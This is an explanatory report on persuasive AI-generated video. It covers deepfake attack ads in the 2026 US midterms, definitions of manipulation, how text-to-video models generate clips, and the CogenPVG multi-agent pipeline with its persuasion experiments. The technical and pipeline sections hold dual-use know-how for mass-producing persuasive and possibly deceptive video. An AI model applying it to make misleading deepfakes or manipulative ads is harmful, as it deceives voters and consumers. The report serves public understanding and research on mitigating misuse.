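# Persuasive AI-Generated Video: How It Is Made, How Well It Persuades, and What Can Be Done About Its Misuse

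## What counts as persuasive AI-generated video?

Persuasive AI-generated video is video made wholly or largely by generative models and intended to change what viewers believe, feel or do. A generative model is a program that learns patterns from large collections of existing pictures, sound or text and then produces new material of the same kind. Companies use such video to sell products, political campaigns use it to win votes, governments use it to spread propaganda, and criminals use it to defraud people. "Persuasive" refers to the video's purpose, so a video that persuades no one still counts.

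One example is an attack ad against Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan in the 2026 US midterm elections. A political group called Front Line Action had released it by early October. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, describes a fabricated family photo of El-Sayed with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs. In another invented scene, El-Sayed, his half-sister and Piker play a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The ad carries a written and spoken disclaimer that its makers used artificial intelligence "in whole or in part". The group is aligned with the Republican senator Ted Cruz and spent over $92,000 on advertising against El-Sayed, according to eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026).

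A video can be synthetic, deceptive or persuasive without being the other two, but people arguing about an ad like this tend to confuse the three.

### Synthetic or deceptive

The sponsor of the El-Sayed ad admits that it is synthetic. Michigan law requires campaigns to disclose AI in their ads (Axios, *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes*, 2026).

Whether the ad is deceptive is harder to settle, because it could mislead viewers about how the pictures were made or about what El-Sayed believes. The disclaimer deals only with the pictures, so a viewer who reads it knows that no camera recorded the board game but may still think that El-Sayed would celebrate the attacks of 11 September 2001. The German broadcaster DW rated the 9/11 allegation against El-Sayed false, finding that it conflates his views with those of Piker, a supporter who said in 2019 that America had "deserved" the attacks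 and has since walked the remark back. Front Line Action told CNN that its ad rests on El-Sayed's own statements and on records about him and people associated with his campaign. By citing associates, the group partly concedes DW's point, because their words are not El-Sayed's.

Other ads don't tell viewers that they use AI. In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund, a group aligned with Senate Republicans, ran AI-generated scenes of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments. Solender notes that the ads, which mocked reported campaign spending on hair and makeup, did not disclose the use of AI and that Georgia law did not require them to.

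Video can also deceive without AI. James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, once compared the ideal southern border to the porch of a house, with both a "giant welcome mat" and "a lock on the door". PolitiFact found that critics often quote the mat and leave out the lock. A real recording of the remark that ended before he mentioned the lock would mislead viewers in the same way. A group called Citizens for Sanity also left out the lock, but used AI to generate a scene in which Talarico rolls out a mat for cheering men with tattoos and guns.

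Shop videos that software assembles from a seller's own product pictures are at the harmless end, as are ads that disclose their use of AI. *AI-Empowered Persuasive Video Generation* (Liu and Yu, 2021) surveys the first kind. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an ad of the second kind by Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, which used deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to mock an opponent and closed with the narrator saying it was a parody made with AI video tools.

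| | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded** | A promotional video assembled from a seller's own accurate pictures and clips | A recording of Talarico's border remark, cut before "a lock on the door" (a hypothetical cut of a real quotation) |
| **Synthetic** | Wall's AI parody, openly labelled as one | The salon scenes of Ossoff, with no AI disclosure |

Some of these placements are generous. Wall's label came at the end, so viewers who stopped watching early never heard it. The El-Sayed ad belongs in the right-hand column if viewers take the cards for his opinions, no matter how prominent its disclaimer is. Style also matters. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) observes that cartoonish ads for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, worked more like memes than deepfakes.

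A deepfake is synthetic video or audio that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. A video can be a deepfake even if the words in it are genuine. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes a Republican ad in which a computer-altered Talarico faces the camera and recites social media posts that he really wrote years earlier. The ad was labeled "AI-generated", but it is still a deepfake because Talarico never filmed it. An AI ad from the New York governor's race starred a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to pay children. That character is not a deepfake because it does not depict a real person.

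An AI avatar is a synthetic presenter. Software generates its speech and facial movements from a script. Many avatars resemble no one in particular. An avatar that copies a real person and says things that person never said is also a deepfake.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Liu and Yu take their definition of persuasion from the communication scholar Richard Perloff. They define it as an attempt to change other people's attitudes or behaviour through a message, while those people remain free to choose. This excludes force and threats but includes attempts that fail, such as an unsuccessful ad.

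Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, while what researchers call rational persuasion relies on open argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, whereas *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats the two as overlapping but distinct. The broader definition of persuasion, which includes manipulation, is practical for studying video because an experiment can show that attitudes changed without showing whether argument or manipulation changed them.

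The more serious disagreement is over how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. Many definitions rely on concealment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and a definition quoted in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) requires the influence to be covert. The El-Sayed ad looks largely legitimate by this test, because anyone watching an attack ad knows that the sponsor wants to change votes, and this sponsor also disclosed the use of AI.

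Another test for manipulation is whether the influence bypasses reason. A chatbot that guilt-trips someone into a donation would fail it. But *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that the test is both too narrow and too broad. Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without bypassing anyone's reason. People also accept what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, so the test would wrongly count an honest witness as a manipulator.

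Philosophers have also proposed that manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that breaks the norms as the manipulator sees them. The paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, but rejects it. On this account, whether the El-Sayed ad was manipulative would depend on what Front Line Action's staff believed, which can't be determined from the video itself. If they sincerely thought that the cards reflected the candidate's views, they tricked nobody, even if they were wrong.

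*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) offers a definition that suits video better because it considers the output and its likely effect. It defines AI output as manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behavior, beliefs or preferences by exploiting mental biases and shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their autonomy or the quality of their decisions. The paper acknowledges that rational and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice because many conversations mix the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes drawing attention to something a person fears, and heightening that fear, among the tactics one could reasonably call manipulation. Many attack ads filmed with ordinary cameras would fit that description.

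### Two routes to a changed attitude

Much of the work on persuasive video draws on the Elaboration Likelihood Model (ELM), which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. "Elaboration" here means thinking about the content of a message. The model describes a central route to persuasion, in which people weigh the arguments and change their attitude if they find them good, and a peripheral route, in which they react to cues such as looks, mood or the apparent standing of the source.

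In *CogenPVG*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested software that makes persuasive videos, and one of the test topics was urging people to buy a used car. A viewer of such a video takes the central route if they compare the price of a used car with that of a new one, consider the likely repairs and conclude that the used car is the better deal. Someone half watching on a phone, who warms to the idea because the narrator is friendly and the music cheerful, takes the peripheral route. A single video can offer material for both, and the route depends on how the viewer processes it.

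Liu and Yu report that the theory favours peripheral cues when viewers lack the motivation to analyse a message, cannot process the information, or hold a neutral attitude. Cues may do little to persuade people who already think badly of the proposal. If that is right, an ad that relies on veils and playing cards is most likely to persuade voters who know little about the candidate and are not paying close attention.

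Persuasion through the peripheral route is not necessarily manipulation, though *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* gives emotional framing as an example of influence through peripheral cues. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* points out that relying on a shortcut is rational when the cue goes along with the quality that matters. Trusting a person in a white coat about medicine usually works, because most people who wear one in a clinic have medical training. Video generation weakens that link, since anyone can now produce a video of a calm speaker wearing a white coat in a clinic without involving a doctor.

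### How researchers measure persuasion

El-Sayed won the seat, according to Michigan Public's *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race* (2026), but his win does not show what effect the ad had. He might have won by more without it, or it might have angered his supporters into voting. Nobody can observe the same election without the ad, and the people who saw it may already have differed from those who did not.

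A randomised experiment gets around this. Researchers recruit a group of people and let chance decide who watches the video and who goes into a control group, which watches something unrelated or nothing at all. With enough participants, chance makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else. Everyone then rates their agreement with a statement, often on a five-point scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The estimate is a subtraction:

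effect = average rating in the video group − average rating in the control group

If the video group averages 3.4 and the control group 3.2, the video moved attitudes by about 0.2 points, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. Many studies also ask the question beforehand and record each person's change, called the attitude shift.

A study's control group determines how to interpret the effect it measures. Comparing people who watched the video with people who watched nothing relevant tests whether the video persuades at all. Comparing them with people who read the same argument as text tests whether video adds anything to the argument, and comparing them with people who watched a conventionally filmed version tests whether AI production matters.

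The CogenPVG experiments measured persuasion in two ways. Xiao and colleagues first found that people moved 0.60 of a point towards the intended position after watching the system's videos, against 0.13 to 0.44 for five comparison systems. This is decent evidence about which system persuades better, but weaker evidence about how far AI video persuades, because the comparison was with other AI-assembled videos and people may shift their answers a little just because they are asked twice. The researchers also had 36 participants judge which of two videos was more persuasive, which doesn't measure whether the videos changed the participants' own minds. Participants favoured CogenPVG over every other system, but the two rounds of judging agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.325 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

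Xiao and colleagues also used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a simulated viewer. Its attitude moved 3.27 points on average when they set it to start at 1, and 1.59 points when it started at the neutral midpoint. The human figure of 0.60 pools people with different starting attitudes, so it is not directly comparable. Still, the gap is a reason not to substitute simulated viewers for real ones.

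Sponsors want to influence behaviour as well as attitudes. Advertisers often track the click-through rate (CTR), the share of times an ad is shown that lead to a click. Clicks are real behaviour and easy to count, but people also click out of curiosity or outrage. Random assignment matters here too, because if a platform shows one ad mainly to the people most likely to click, a higher CTR may reflect the audience rather than the ad. The same video can also affect votes, turnout and donations differently. New York University's Center on Tech Policy, quoted by eNCA, expects AI political ads to be better at mobilising voters or raising money than at changing which candidate people choose. This is an informed forecast, and testing it would require measuring each outcome separately.

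### From assembled clips to generated films

"Persuasive video generation" used to mean mainly the automatic editing of existing material. When Liu and Yu surveyed the field in 2021, the typical user was a small seller on a shopping platform such as Taobao or Lazada who could not afford a production team. The seller supplied pictures and clips, and the software picked the best ones, put them in a persuasive order and added touches such as music. Generative video models existed, but Liu and Yu noted that they could produce only videos without sophisticated storylines, such as talking heads and virtual clothes fittings.

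By 2026, a user of CogenPVG had to supply only a topic and a position on it, and the topic no longer had to be a product. Agents, which are language models that plan steps and call tools, searched the web for evidence, wrote the script, generated the images, video clips, narration and music, and edited them together. Xiao and colleagues tested the system on 36 messages across 18 themes and had it argue both for and against each one. The system uses ready-made models to generate the media, so its developers can swap in better ones as they appear.

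## How does a model turn a prompt into video with sound?

Systems like CogenPVG usually generate their moving pictures with a ready-made text-to-video model, which produces video from a written description (the prompt) and often takes images or sound as extra input. Suppose a car dealer asks one for ten seconds of a red hatchback on a coast road while a narrator states the price. The model has to fill every frame with plausible colours, keep the car the same throughout and match the sound to the picture.

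Companies publish little about how their best models work. Two of the fuller accounts, Alibaba's *Wan* (2025) and Kandinsky Lab's *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), come from teams that gave their models away. Both systems remove noise from a compressed version of the video over many steps, then convert the result into frames.

### Shrinking the problem

At 24 frames a second, the dealer's clip has 240 frames. Each frame is 1280 by 720, or 921,600 pixels, and each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue. The whole clip therefore needs about 664 million numbers.

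An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a video into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder rebuilds the frames from that grid. Wan's autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4, but stores 16 numbers at each point of the grid instead of the three that describe a pixel. This works because neighbouring pixels and consecutive frames are mostly alike, though some fine detail is lost. The comparisons in *Wan* show that weaker autoencoders blur lips and distort lettering even when they only compress and rebuild a real video.

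The model then divides the latent into patches of 2 by 2 points and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the main network processes as one unit.

| Stage | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values | 240 × 720 × 1280 × 3 | about 664 million |
| Latent values | 60 × 90 × 160 × 16 | about 13.8 million |
| Tokens | 60 × 45 × 80 | 216,000 |
| Token pairs | 216,000 × 216,000 | about 47 billion |

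These compression factors are illustrative. They follow Wan's design, leaving aside its separate treatment of the first frame, and other systems use different ones.

The pairs matter because the main network is a transformer, which relies on an operation called attention. For each token, attention computes how relevant every other token is and mixes in information accordingly. This helps keep the car the same red from the first second to the ninth. With full attention, every attention layer compares all 47 billion pairs, and doubling the clip's length quadruples that number. Alibaba's team found that attention can take up to 95% of training time once a sequence reaches a million tokens. With the same compression factors, a 30-second clip at 1920 by 1080 pixels would have about 1.5 million tokens and 2.1 trillion pairs, which helps explain why models made only short clips for so long.

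### From noise to a clip

Wan and Kandinsky both learn by a method called flow matching. Developers take the latent of a real video, x₁, and a latent of the same size filled with random noise, x₀. They mix the two in a proportion set by t, a number between 0 and 1:

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

At t = 0 the mixture xₜ is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean video. As t rises, the mixture moves from one to the other in a straight line, at the constant velocity x₁ − x₀. The transformer learns to predict this velocity from the mixture. Its training objective is to make the following error as small as possible:

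L(θ) = E ‖u(xₜ, c, t; θ) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Here u is the velocity the transformer predicts, c is the video's caption encoded as numbers, and θ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The double bars with the square mean that the differences are squared and added over the whole latent. E is the average over many videos with their captions, random noises and values of t.

For example, a single latent value might be 0.8 in the video and −0.4 in the noise. At t = 0.25 the mixture is −0.1, and the correct velocity is 1.2. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 adds 0.9, which brings the value to 0.8, the same as in the video.

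When the dealer orders a clip, there is no x₁ to aim for. The software starts from fresh noise, runs the transformer to get a velocity, moves the latent a small step of size Δ in that direction, and repeats:

xₜ₊Δ = xₜ + Δ·u(xₜ, c, t; θ)

The model works in small steps because many videos fit the prompt, and a network trained on squared error predicts something close to their average. If it took one large step, the result would look like a blur. Small steps move the latent gradually toward one of those videos, and the rough layout usually appears before the detail. Models commonly take a few dozen steps. Developers can reduce the number by distillation, which means training a faster model to reach a similar result in fewer steps. Kandinsky Lab got down to 10 runs of the network this way. At the end, the decoder turns the finished latent into frames.

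Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt produces a different clip each time. An advertiser can get many variants cheaply but may have to throw many away.

### Making the model follow the prompt

A separate network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into the numbers c. Wan's transformer then uses cross-attention, which works like ordinary attention except that the video tokens receive information from the prompt instead of from each other.

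This works only if the model has learned from good captions, and most videos come without any. Kandinsky Lab had other AI models write captions, then rewrite each one at four levels of detail. It used the longest version for 70% of training examples. Developers also select the training data carefully. Alibaba's team discarded about half of its initial data in a first round of filtering. It screened out AI-generated images because it found that even a share below 10% could noticeably harm the results.

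Even so, a model often follows a prompt only loosely, so most systems exaggerate the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. At each step the software runs the transformer with the prompt and again without it, and combines the two velocities:

û = u(xₜ, ∅, t; θ) + w·[u(xₜ, c, t; θ) − u(xₜ, ∅, t; θ)]

The symbol ∅ stands for an empty prompt, û is the velocity the software uses, and w is the guidance scale. The part in square brackets is the difference the prompt makes. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, at w = 1 the result is the model's ordinary prediction for the prompt, and values above 1 exaggerate the prompt's effect. If a velocity is 0.9 without the prompt and 1.2 with it, a scale of 5 gives 0.9 + 5 × (1.2 − 0.9) = 2.4. High scales keep the video closer to the prompt but tend to produce garish colours and less variety.

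Classifier-free guidance works only if the model has also been trained without captions. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* lists an "unconditional" probability of 0.1, which in such systems normally means that about one in ten training examples had its caption removed. The method is called "classifier-free" because an older one needed a second network, a classifier, to steer the output.

### Reference images and sound

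A particular face or package is hard to describe in words, so models also accept pictures. In Kandinsky's image mode, the software encodes the reference picture and places it in the sequence next to the noisy video. A marker distinguishes the reference from the part the transformer should clean up, and a position code sets where in the clip the reference belongs. Kandinsky Lab tested each signal by altering it in the trained model. Marking everything as reference almost stopped the noise removal, and giving the picture a later position code made it shape the corresponding later part of the clip.

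Commercial models accept more material. ByteDance's model accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, according to the report *Seedance 2.0* (2026). A user can take a character's looks from one file and the camera movement or rhythm of the action from another.

Some systems make a silent video and add a soundtrack afterwards, but the speech and lips then have to be matched. ByteDance's *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes a single framework that generates sound and picture together. Kandinsky Lab's larger model also generates them together, using a video stream with 19 billion weights, an audio stream with 5 billion, and another 5 billion weights that connect the two. Both streams begin as noise. In every block of the network, the video tokens use information from the audio tokens and vice versa, so the picture and sound develop together. If the lips are starting to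 close in the video, for example, the audio stream can place a "p" or a "b" at that moment.

The audio stream first trained on 40 million soundtracks, and then both streams trained together on 7 million clips with sound. The team kept clips showing people only if their lip-sync score was at least 3 out of 5, because badly dubbed footage would teach the model bad timing. During joint training, the team also added different amounts of noise to the sound and the picture, so the model learned to use whichever was clearer to work out the other. The model must be able to do this to add sound to an existing video.

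### Avatars, lip-syncing and cloned voices

A text-to-video model generates a whole scene, whereas an AI avatar system only has to animate a presenter, while the background, clothes and camera angle usually stay the same. Avatar systems suit long product explanations and newsreader-style clips because they have much less to keep consistent.

Lip-syncing software changes even less. It redraws the area around the mouth in an existing video to match a new soundtrack, while the rest of the frame can remain a genuine recording. A company might use it to dub an advertisement into Spanish, but the same process can also make a deepfake.

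Voice cloning produces only audio. One network condenses a recording of a speaker into numbers that capture qualities such as pitch, timbre and accent. A speech generator then uses those numbers to turn any script into speech, much as a video model uses the encoded prompt. The result can narrate a video, drive an avatar or be used on its own in a phone call.

General models are increasingly able to do these jobs too. ByteDance's team tested how faithfully Seedance 2.0 reproduces the appearance and voice in its reference files. Kandinsky can animate a still picture of a person so that they speak with their lips in sync with the audio.

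### What the models could do in late 2026

By late November 2026, a model could generate enough video in one run to fill a standard 30-second television slot. The Chinese start-up Sand.ai released MAGI-2, a model with 480 billion weights, on 25 November. 界面's *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026) puts its price at 0.5 yuan a second, a tenth of the price of ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. At that rate, a 30-second clip costs 15 yuan, or a little over two US dollars. The model also accepts scripts of up to 20,000 characters and can plan shots from a short synopsis, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). In a demonstration, it solved a sudoku inside a video, given only the instruction and a picture of the puzzle.

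Google announced Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash three weeks earlier. It costs 30% less than the previous version, according to Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026) reports that Google is adding the model to Google Ads and other products, and that Google says it keeps faces, clothes, brand colours and the lettering on packages consistent across camera angles. Every clip carries an invisible watermark. People without a subscription can try some of the features in Google's Flow and Vids, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. Two Chinese models released in the autumn, Kling 4.0 and Vidu Q4 Preview, produce video at up to 4K, the resolution of most new televisions. 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* describes both as part of a price war.

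| Model and maker | Longest clip | Resolution | Price per second | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-2, Sand.ai | 30 s | 1080p | 0.5 yuan (about $0.07) | Release planned | 界面, 量子位 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, Google | 15 s | 720p, upscaled to 1080p or 4K | $0.07 at 720p | Not released | 凤凰网科技 |
| Kling 4.0, Kuaishou | 30 s | 4K | Not given | Not released | 钛媒体 |
| Vidu Q4 Preview, Shengshu | Not given | 4K | From 0.09 yuan (about $0.01) | Not released | 钛媒体 |
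| Seedance 2.0, ByteDance | 15 s | 720p | Not given | Not released | *Seedance 2.0* |
| Kandinsky 6.0 Video, Kandinsky Lab | 5 s | Upscaled to 1080p | No fee, but users need hardware | Open | *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* |

The prices are only roughly comparable. Vidu's is the lowest on offer and may not cover 4K. Resolution can also mislead, because a second model, called an upscaler, can enlarge a small video and fill in plausible detail. Viewers don't necessarily prefer the higher-resolution clip. On Arena, a website where people vote between two clips without knowing which model made them, Seedance 2.0 at 720p led Google's Veo 3.1 at 1080p by 79 points in April 2026. Under the usual formula for such scores, that lead means Seedance would win about 61% of direct comparisons.

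By mid-November, Seedance 2.0 had fallen to sixth in Arena's video ranking, one place above its successor, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Rankings also depend on who is testing. MiniMax's H3 came first among Chinese models in SuperCLUE, an October test of turning images into video. But some rivals, including Seedance 2.5, scored zero on tasks they would not or could not complete. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) lists restrictions on showing real people among the reasons, so a model can lose points for a rule that makes deepfakes harder to create. None of these rankings measures whether a video persuades anyone.

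Sound has become standard, and by mid-November at least one model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, ranked in the top three for quality, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). MiniMax presents H3 as open in its model card, which *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (2026) cites under the title "An open omni-modal generation model". But Kandinsky Lab, which released its own weights, judged in October that open models still trailed closed ones in clip length, resolution and synchronisation. Alibaba released the weights of its early Wan models, the smallest of which runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card, but Kandinsky Lab lists the later Wan 2.6 as closed.

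Openness matters for misuse because a company can refuse requests made through its own service but has little control over copies that people run themselves. A company can also withdraw its service. OpenAI closed the website and app for Sora, one of the best-known video models, on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for the version that other companies could access from their own software.

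The remaining faults are smaller than before, but still visible. ByteDance itself says Seedance 2.0 can produce slight deformations, implausible motion in unusual situations, distorted audio, and lip-sync errors when several people speak. In the company's tests, about 15% of clips made from text scored below 3 out of 5 for following the prompt, and only about half scored 4 or more. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a hands-on comparison from November, reports that professional video makers complained of a lead character whose face changes between shots, noodles that twirl unnaturally, and shop signs full of garbled Chinese characters.

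Failed attempts cost money, and the DoNews testers had spent 100 yuan after only a few videos. At MAGI-2's price, a dealer who keeps one 30-second take in five would pay 75 yuan (about eleven dollars) for each take kept.

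## How does software turn a point of view into a finished persuasive video?

A text-to-video model produces clips, but a persuasive video also needs a claim, reasons to believe it and an order for presenting them. Earlier software left the claim to the seller, while newer systems also write the argument.

### Scoring and ordering a seller's pictures

In their 2021 survey, published in a journal in 2023, Liu and Yu divided the work into three steps: understanding the source material, arranging a storyline, and post-production.

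The software first scores each picture for the emotion it arouses, its beauty and how memorable it is. There is no formula for beauty, so developers take a network that already recognises objects and train it further on people's ratings. One collection used for this has about 255,000 photographs from a contest website, with an average of 210 ratings each. For memorability, researchers show people a rapid stream of images and ask them to press a button whenever one repeats. Images that many people recognise get high scores. A photo of a car at sunset could score well on all three measures without giving a buyer any useful information about the car.

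For the second step, developers had no large public collection of persuasive storylines to learn from, so they borrowed rules from film-making and advertising research, such as opening with a wide shot and gradually moving to a close-up. A system that Liu, Yu and others built in 2019 estimated a sequence's persuasiveness from its beauty, its emotional intensity and the difference between neighbouring pictures, which was a proxy for the amount of information. It combined these using a Wundt curve, in which persuasiveness rises with stimulation up to a peak and then drops quickly.

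Post-production adds music, visual effects and movement. Liu and Yu warned that animating a still picture can misinform viewers, because the software has to invent whatever the picture leaves out, such as the back of a new product. They also knew of no way to measure a video's persuasiveness without human viewers.

### From a stance to a storyboard

CogenPVG starts with the argument. The user enters a topic and a stance, such as "buy a used car" and "supporting", and the system works through four stages. In each stage, a generator agent produces a draft, a critic agent scores it from 1 to 10 against fixed criteria and suggests changes, and the generator tries again. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 runs the generators and the older GPT-4o runs the critics.

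| Stage | What the generator makes | What the critic looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Viewpoints, evidence from the web, reasoning | Relevance, depth, breadth, significance, accuracy, precision, sufficient evidence, clarity, logic |
| Storyboard | Chapters and shots, with narration, mood and music | Digestible parts, conversational language, nothing superfluous, fitting emotion |
| Assets | Images, clips, voiceover, music | Emphasis on the key object, a natural voice, nothing superfluous, fitting emotion |
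| Editing | Captions and on-screen text | Text close to what it describes, highlighted key words, nothing superfluous, fitting emotion |

The argument critic serves the central route of the ELM, and its criteria come from Richard Paul and Linda Elder's model of critical thinking. The other critics serve the peripheral route. Their criteria rest on two findings from psychology: people accept a message more readily if it is easy to process, and their feelings influence their judgements.

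For the used car, the argument generator considers the benefits of buying used and the drawbacks of buying new. It might choose the purchase price, the value a new car loses in its first years, and the better model a buyer can get for the same money. It then runs three web searches for each viewpoint, extracts exact figures and the names of authoritative institutions, and writes out the reasoning. If the draft only called used cars "much cheaper", the critic could ask for a number under the precision criterion. Xiao and colleagues describe a search tool only for the generator, so the critic apparently judges whether a source seems reliable without looking it up.

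The storyboard generator groups these arguments into chapters, gives each chapter an emotion and a style of music, and divides it into shots. Each shot has a purpose, a scene, a camera movement and lines of narration. A chapter on lost value could have an uneasy mood and open with a new car leaving the showroom, while the chapter on savings could be cheerful. The critic might recommend replacing "residual value" with "what you can sell it for".

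To make a clip, the asset generator first creates several candidates for the opening frame and picks the one with the fewest faults. If the critic recommends a change, such as a more prominent price sticker, the generator edits the image instead of starting again from a new description. ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 pro then animates the frame. Other models supply the voice and music. Because GPT-4o could not process sound in this set-up, a second model analyzes the audio for the critic.

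In the last stage, the system places a few words beside the most important object in each shot, highlights numbers and emotive words in the captions, and joins the chapters with fades.

The critics assess how well a video serves the user's chosen stance, whatever it is. Xiao and colleagues also had the system argue against buying a used car, and it again found specific evidence. The breadth criterion at the argument stage includes considering the opposing view, but the later critics favour cutting anything that doesn't help persuade, so a frank line about repair bills could be cut.

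### How the videos performed

The 36 test messages, each argued both ways, gave 72 persuasion goals. Three of the five comparison systems were built by other groups: MM-StoryAgent, which makes narrated storybooks; Anim-Director, which makes animations; and VideoGen, a commercial service that assembles stock clips. The other two are simplified versions of CogenPVG. AutoPVG gives the whole job to one agent, which follows the same persuasion principles but has no critics. DirectPVG keeps only the generators from the last three stages, without the persuasion theory.

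| System | Average attitude shift | CogenPVG judged more persuasive | Tie | Other system judged more persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogenPVG | 0.604 | – | – | – |
| AutoPVG | 0.444 | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| DirectPVG | 0.347 | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| VideoGen | 0.257 | 69% | 12% | 19% |
| MM-StoryAgent | 0.243 | 64% | 14% | 22% |
| Anim-Director | 0.127 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Two of the outside systems were at a disadvantage because they were designed to tell stories. When given the used-car topic, Anim-Director dropped the comparison between new and used cars and ended by recommending that viewers buy a car they liked. Beating it shows only what we would expect, that software designed for persuasion persuades better than software designed for stories.

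AutoPVG is a stronger competitor, and CogenPVG's lead over it is less certain. The study collected 864 attitude ratings, 144 for each system, so the 0.16-point lead amounts to about 23 points in total. The paper gives no margins of error for its averages. If individual shifts had a standard deviation of about one point, a reasonable guess on a five-point scale, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two systems would be about 0.23 points. The lead over AutoPVG could therefore be due to chance, but the leads over the outside systems probably are not. The head-to-head votes favour CogenPVG more clearly, with about 71 wins to 32 losses against AutoPVG. However, the two rounds of judging agreed only modestly, so the result for any single pair of videos is weak evidence.

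The judging panel was small, all participants were native Chinese speakers watching videos in Chinese, and the team had removed defence and veterans' affairs from the topics as potentially sensitive. The team did not follow up with participants to see whether the shifts lasted. Participants rated how memorable the videos were, but these ratings are only predictions of what they would remember.

The study also did not compare the videos with text, although a separate group could have read the written argument that CogenPVG produces in its first stage. It is therefore unclear how much of the shift came from the pictures, voice and music.

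### Why one kind of critic did worse than none

Xiao and colleagues ran an ablation study on 36 of the goals to find out what the critics contributed. They removed some or all of the critics and had people rate the resulting videos from 1 to 5.

| Critics in use | Persuasiveness | Argument quality | Credibility | Emotional effect | Ease of understanding | Memorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
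| All four | 3.764 | 3.542 | 3.278 | 3.556 | 4.069 | 3.431 |
| None | 3.569 | 3.327 | 2.957 | 3.020 | 3.783 | 2.980 |
| Storyboard, asset and editing critics | 3.417 | 3.245 | 3.060 | 3.264 | 3.740 | 3.038 |
| Argument critic | 3.167 | 3.241 | 3.135 | 2.981 | 3.596 | 2.852 |

The worst version had only the argument critic, which repeatedly prompts for more evidence and exact figures. It had no later critic to break the material into manageable pieces or simplify the language. Viewers found its videos more credible than those made without critics, but harder to follow and less memorable. For example, a used-car video might present reliable depreciation figures too quickly for viewers to absorb.

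Videos made without the argument critic had more emotional effect than those made with no critics but slightly weaker arguments, as one would expect from polishing a script whose arguments hadn't been improved. Human raters also found them more credible than the videos made with no critics, 3.060 against 2.957. Only the simulated viewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated them less credible. Xiao and colleagues nonetheless write that the extra emotion came at the expense of credibility.

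The team suggests more broadly that the two routes to persuasion must be balanced, and that emphasising one can interfere with the other. This is plausible, but the study did not test for interference directly. The pairwise results in the appendix are consistent with 72 ratings for each version. Using the same guess about spread as before, the margin of error on a difference would be about 0.33. The argument critic's deficit of 0.40 against no critics slightly exceeds that margin, but the other critics' deficit of 0.15 and the full system's advantage of 0.195 over no critics are both within it. The appendix also reports that the full system beat the version without critics in 46% of comparisons and lost 25%, but these figures are calculated from the same ratings.

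Gemini's ratings did not show this pattern. Gemini rated the version without critics lowest, and its four persuasiveness scores all fell between 4.67 and 4.80. A team relying only on Gemini would have concluded that every critic helps.

Each CogenPVG video cost $2.21 and took 33.7 minutes to make, compared with $0.89 and 18.2 minutes for DirectPVG. Making one CogenPVG video for each of the 72 goals would therefore cost about $159. CogenPVG's language models also processed almost ten times as much input text as DirectPVG's. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their system places no extra restrictions on what users ask for, so malicious users could exploit it.

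### Getting the product right

An advertisement also has to show the right product, which video models often fail to do. *AdProducer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on short briefs for 305 products. When given the brief directly, no model scored above 6.3 out of 100 for showing the product correctly or above 16.9 for accurate on-screen text. Nàdar Gin comes in a clear bottle with a green hand-lettered label, but one model drew an amber bottle with a red label.

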